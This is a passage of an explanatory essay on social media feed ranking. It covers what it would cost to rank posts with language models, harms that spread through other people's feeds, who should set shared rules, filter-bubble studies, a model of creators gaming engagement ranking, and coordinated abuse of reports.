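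Enforcement could be weak. The state's consumer protection division must enforce the Act within its existing budget, and the maximum fine is $2,500 per violation, which Meta takes in about every third of a second. If each affected user counts as a separate violation, a failure affecting 100,000 users could lead to fines of up to $250 million, but the Act doesn't specify how to count violations. The courts' power to order a company to comply may be more useful than the fines.

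### What a language model would cost

Even a ranker with full access has to pay for computing. Language models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, with one price for text the model reads and a higher one for text it writes. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- The ranker scores 500 text posts a day for one user, at 100 tokens per post.
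- The user's written instructions take 400 tokens, and each score takes 10 tokens to write.
- A small model costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, and a large one costs $3 and $15. These are round figures close to 2025 list prices.

If the ranker sends posts one at a time, the model processes the instructions 500 times a day, for a total of 250,000 input tokens. In batches of 20, it processes them only 25 times, and the total falls to 60,000. The output is 5,000 tokens a day in both cases.

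| Method | Small model, per day | Large model, per day |
|---|---|---|
| One post at a time | 2.7 cents | 83 cents |
| Batches of 20 | 0.8 cents | 26 cents |

Meta earns about 19 cents a day in advertising from each daily user. On these assumptions, a small model working in batches would cost about 4% of that, while a large one would cost more than the user brings in. Prices change quickly, and halving both prices would halve every figure in the table.

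More elaborate requests cost more. Someone who picked 39 of the values in Alexandria's library would need 19,500 ratings a day, which would cost about 8 cents to write with the small model. Video would cost more than text. If a model needs 5,000 tokens to process a short clip, 500 clips would cost 25 cents a day, not counting the cost of writing the scores. Sharing one rating of each clip among all users would avoid most of this cost, except for requests in a user's own words.

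MySky, which shares its ratings in this way, provides a rough check on the arithmetic. It has 60,000 daily users and a bill of thousands of dollars a month. If that bill were $6,000, each daily user would cost about a third of a cent per day.

Ranking text costs little enough that a large platform could pay for it from advertising revenue. An outside ranker on X or Facebook would get none of that revenue, because the platform would still sell the ads, but it could charge users directly. Running the small model in batches costs about 24 cents a month, so a monthly fee of a dollar would cover the computing, though not the wages of anyone who maintains the service. Bluesky's feed builders mostly do that work without pay.

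## Effects of chosen feeds on other people

Even if everyone could access and afford a feed that suited them, some of those feeds would harm other people. Someone who enjoys alarming health stories may pass a false one to a cousin, and someone who enjoys watching strangers get mocked may join in. The cousin and the strangers have no control over these feeds, which is the best reason for making some ranking decisions centrally.

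### Harm from other people's feeds

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) uses an example in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* to explain how small acts can add up to a serious harm. A man in a sealed tank will drown if it holds more than 700 litres of water. A thousand people each press a button that adds one litre and earns them a reward. The man drowns, although no single press makes the difference.

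Feeds can combine people's actions in a similar way. Suppose a post mocking a woman reaches 20,000 people, and one in every 1,000 sends her an insult. She gets 20 insults, although almost everyone who saw the post did nothing. Changing her own ranker would not reduce that number, but she would get only 10 if half of the 20,000 had chosen a ranker that hid such posts.

A victim of abuse can block the people who write to her, but Lazar considers it unfair to leave victims, who often belong to already disadvantaged groups, to police abuse themselves. Lazar also argues that people who accept a platform's rules can't consent on behalf of others whom the platform harms. People who pick a ranker from a menu can't consent for others either.

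The size of these effects is uncertain. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms' long experiments with chronological feeds measured effects only on the feeds' viewers, not their peers or the people who write posts. There is some evidence that ranking affects what groups believe. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment, published in 2026, in which simple changes to the rule for selecting content affected the beliefs people formed. Someone who chooses a feed for enjoyment has little reason to pick the rule that makes a group's beliefs more accurate.

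### What a choice of ranker leaves out

One of Lazar's two objections to middleware is that it deals only with the ranker. Other features of the platform also affect how people treat each other, such as whether accounts use real names, whether people can add a comment when they repost, and what moderators remove. In the example, people could still insult the woman from anonymous accounts, whichever ranker they used.

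The other objection is more serious. Choices that are best for each person can produce a result that is bad for everyone, so allocating attention well requires considering all the users together. Suppose each of a town's 1,000 residents would rather see one more funny video than a notice about the water board's next meeting. Each choice is sensible, because one more reader hardly matters. But if they all choose the video, nobody monitors the board. A ranker designed to serve the whole town could show the notice to 50 residents at a time, and each of them would give up very little.

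Individual choice can fall short in this way, but central ranking doesn't necessarily do better. A company that runs every feed could take the whole town into account, but the formulas described earlier score each post for one viewer at a time. Lazar is more hopeful about personal agents, which could try to reduce collective harms and coordinate with each other.

User control may also fail the users themselves. Few people change their settings, and those who do usually choose among options that software has already narrowed by learning from other people's behaviour. Users can also correct only the effects they notice. If a feed made someone slightly more anxious each month, they could still prefer it to its rivals every time they compared them, because its posts would look better each day. Cities inspect restaurants for a similar reason, since diners can judge the cooking but can't see the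 kitchen.

Independent auditors could do a similar job for feeds, though users might struggle to tell a good auditor from a bad one. Slow harms are a reason not to rely on choice alone, but a weaker reason to leave everything to one company, because they would be at least as hard to detect if everybody had the same ranker, with no other to compare it with.

### Minimum rules and who sets them

The usual reply to these objections is to let users choose a ranker but apply some shared rules to every feed. Bluesky already works roughly like this, since it can remove posts from the list an outside feed returns. A shared rule against threats would protect people no matter how many rankers there were.

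Harms that build up across feeds are harder to deal with. If 40 feeds each show the mocking post to 500 people, each builder sees a small audience, but the woman still faces 20,000 readers. Only someone who can see all the feeds can calculate the total and limit the post's reach everywhere. Lazar favours reducing the visibility of such posts over banning the people who wrote them, because none of them did anything very serious and the platform combined their acts into a harm.

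Broader shared rules leave users with less to choose. Ovadya and Thorburn say bridging may be less effective or harder to carry out under middleware, presumably because people can pick a ranker that leaves it out. A platform could require every ranker to include some bridging, but that would take a political decision away from users for a benefit that has been small in trials. Rules against threats and harassment are easier to justify because they protect identifiable people from serious harm.

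Somebody still has to set the rules, and Lazar trusts neither companies nor governments to do it. Companies exist to make a profit, and some have unpredictable owners. Governments could use power over public debate to protect themselves from criticism, and giving that power to democracies would probably help authoritarian governments claim it too. European rules also change what platforms do in countries whose citizens have no vote in Europe. In the experiment that turned X's ranking on, people's political opinions moved in a conservative direction. This is a reason to worry about concentrated power, because any bias in a shared ranker reaches everyone who uses it.

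Lazar proposes that elected governments set a broad mandate but stay out of daily decisions. An independent public body like the BBC could run a platform, or private companies could do so under laws that made them less dependent on engagement and tracking. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a random sample of the public discusses an issue with trained facilitators. Ireland held one on abortion law, and France held one on climate policy. Lazar worries that similar schemes run by platforms would be mostly for show. Meta's Oversight Board has made some good rulings, but Meta decides which questions the board may consider and how to carry out its judgments.

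Trusted curators could do part of the job. A newspaper or charity that runs a feed under its own name could lose its reputation if the feed spreads a false story, whereas nobody holds a private user to account for a slider setting. But curators serve the people who choose them, and someone who wants a hostile feed can find a hostile curator. Most people may not want a hostile feed. When Kolluri and colleagues let X users choose which values to promote, "Quality of Content" and "Imaginative" were among the favourites. However, the woman in the example got her 20 insults from one reader in 1,000, so good choices by most people wouldn't be enough to protect her.

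### Whether people choose narrower feeds

People who can adjust their feeds might do so to avoid views they dislike. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026) tested this with a political news recommender in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* They recruited participants in late 2021, so the study isn't evidence about the newest tools.

The 102 American participants each rated 30 articles over about an hour. Everyone could vote articles up or down. Half also had sliders to set how much they wanted to read about each of 11 topics and how liberal or conservative those articles should be. The researchers measured political diversity on a scale from 0, when all the recommended articles had the same political stance, to 1, when five stances from far left to far right were equally common.

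Diversity fell by 0.17 for people with sliders and 0.16 for people without them. Either drop is roughly the difference between a feed with four equally common stances and one with three. Ordinary voting narrowed the recommendations about as much as the sliders did, at least over an hour.

The articles also became less extreme on average for people with sliders, although the overall difference from the other group was not significant. People who began with strongly partisan recommendations mostly used the sliders to move towards the centre, while people who began with the mildest articles moved slightly the other way. These differences come from groups of about 17 people, and none would be significant after the paper's correction for multiple tests. Moving towards the centre can also make a feed less extreme without making it more varied, since a feed of only centrist articles is as uniform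 as one of only far-left articles.

More recent evidence is less direct. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed people identical posts from an imaginary platform and offered half of them a filter for toxic political content. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose it rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who weren't offered it. In a second experiment, people who saw only positive content gave higher hostility ratings than people who saw a mixture. Filtering may therefore lower people's threshold for seeing a post as hostile, which is a different kind of narrowing from seeing fewer opinions.

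Feeds that users don't control can also narrow what they see. Ohio State University's *How personalized algorithms lead to a distorted view of reality* (2025) describes a study in which people learning about an unfamiliar subject tended to explore only a limited part of the information when an algorithm controlled what they were shown. None of these three studies followed people who had chosen their own ranker on a real social network, so they don't show whether choosing one narrows a feed more than the platform's ranking would.

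### How creators respond to a ranking rule

A popular ranking rule also affects people who don't use it, because it changes what creators make. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can put effort into quality, which readers like, or into tricks such as clickbait, which they dislike. Both increase engagement, but tricks do so with less effort.

In a simple version, let $q$ be the amount of quality in a post and $g$ the amount of trickery:

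$$\text{benefit to the reader}=1+q-g$$

$$\text{engagement}=q+g\qquad\text{cost to the creator}=q+0.1g$$

Readers refuse any post whose benefit is below zero. The platform shows the most engaging of the remaining posts, and its creator receives 1.

| Post | Quality | Tricks | Benefit to the reader | Engagement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality only | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
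| Tricks only | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.54 |

The post with quality alone is best for the reader, but the post with only tricks beats it and takes a quarter of the effort to make. Once a creator has used as many tricks as readers will tolerate, they can add more only if they also improve the post, so the best-made posts contain the most tricks.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in data from the Twitter audit described earlier, using likes to measure quality and an author's anger to measure tricks. Angrier tweets got more likes, but the correlation in the ranked feed was only 0.13. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality because they are a form of engagement.

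The next table uses the model's assumptions to work out what happens when two creators compete and neither can gain by changing strategy.

| The platform ranks by | Average quality of the post shown | Average benefit to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.52 | Almost 0 |
| Random choice | 0 | 1.00 |
| Quality alone | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Engagement ranking gives readers better-made posts than random choice does but leaves them worse off, because creators' tricks cancel out almost everything readers would have gained. Random choice gives creators no reason to make any effort, so readers get only the starting benefit of 1. However, when readers differ in how much trickery they tolerate, engagement ranking can do better than random choice in some versions of the model.

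If tricks take half as much effort as quality, rather than a tenth as much, the average quality of the post shown falls from 0.52 to 0.14, because creators put more of their effort into tricks. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing a ranking formula could improve quality by making it easier to game. But in this example, making tricks harder slightly raises the reader's average benefit, from almost 0 to 0.08, so easier gaming would not help readers. They gain much more if the platform stops rewarding tricks, which requires a way to measure quality.

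### Many rules to game

The model has one ranking rule, which every creator tries to beat. Suppose instead that there are ten rankers with equal audiences, so succeeding on one is worth 0.1. A trick that takes 0.15 in effort and works on only one ranker is no longer worthwhile, but an improvement in quality that takes the same effort and works on all ten still is. Many rankers can therefore encourage better posts if they reward the same kinds of quality and have different weaknesses.

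Quality may also fall if audiences want very different things. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which readers fall into separate groups with very different tolerance for tricks. Each creator can realistically aim at only one group, so has less reason to invest. With ten groups, average quality is at most 0.1, compared with 0.67 when the platform ranks by quality. All the readers in this case use a platform with a single ranking rule, so the result only suggests what might happen with several rankers.

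Bluesky probably has far fewer distinct feed rules than feeds. Keyword rules dominate, and outside tools such as SkyFeed hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024, according to research that Zhou and colleagues cite. The hashtag trick mentioned earlier could therefore get one spam post into many feeds at once. Fake accounts are another threat. Ovadya and Thorburn expect attackers to use them against bridging, as they already do against other rankings. An unpaid builder is less able than a large company to detect fake accounts, although attackers have little reason to target a feed with three subscribers.

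*Whose Posts Get Ranked* (Wang and Singhal, 2026) tested how evenly Bluesky's feeds treat creators. The researchers found 64,853 sets of posts with identical text, published by different authors within two hours of each other, and checked which copies appeared in a feed's top 50. In 33% of the sets, one copy was in the top 50 and another was not. When an author who was new to the feed competed with one whose posts it had shown before, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Newcomers usually lost even when they had more followers.

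Approved-account lists could explain some of this gap. A preference for familiar authors makes a feed harder for spammers to enter, but it also keeps out honest newcomers. Lazar argues that speakers should have a fair chance to reach an audience, and having thousands of feeds to try doesn't guarantee that chance. However, the duplicates were mostly headlines, greetings and fan hashtags, so original posts might fare differently.

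Many rankers are probably harder to game all at once than a single ranker, but easier to game individually. The advantage disappears if most of them use the same simple rule or if most people use the same few feeds.

### Reports and blocks as weapons

People have little reason to abuse a control that affects only their own feed. They have more reason to do so when a company uses their reports, blocks or "not interested" clicks to decide what other people see. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported posts or marked them as unwanted to help themselves or a cause.

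Suppose 20 people honestly report a post, and then a rival group gets 300 accounts to report it too. The total rises from 20 to 320. If the platform counts at most 50 reports per post, the group can still raise the total from 20 to 50. The platform can also give each account a trust score, for example based on how often moderators agreed with its past reports. If each honest report counts as 1 and each of the group's reports counts as 0.05, the group adds only 15, for a total of 35.

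Both defences can weaken honest complaints. Under the cap, separate reports of a real threat from 300 strangers count no more than reports from 50 people. Trust scores may treat the targets of a harassment campaign as a coordinated group if they all send similar reports at once.

A safer approach is to let reports trigger a review without deciding its result. LinkedIn uses reports to choose which posts its human reviewers see first, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A hostile group can then waste reviewers' time but can't get a post removed just by filing many reports. Platforms can also use trust scores to decide which posts to demote immediately and which to send to a reviewer.

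If there were many rankers, each could count only its own subscribers' reports, so a hostile group would have to subscribe to every ranker it wanted to influence. But a small ranker would have few honest reports to compare with the group's. Rankers could share reports to make coordinated campaigns easier to spot, but if they all relied on the shared reports, the group would again have a single target.
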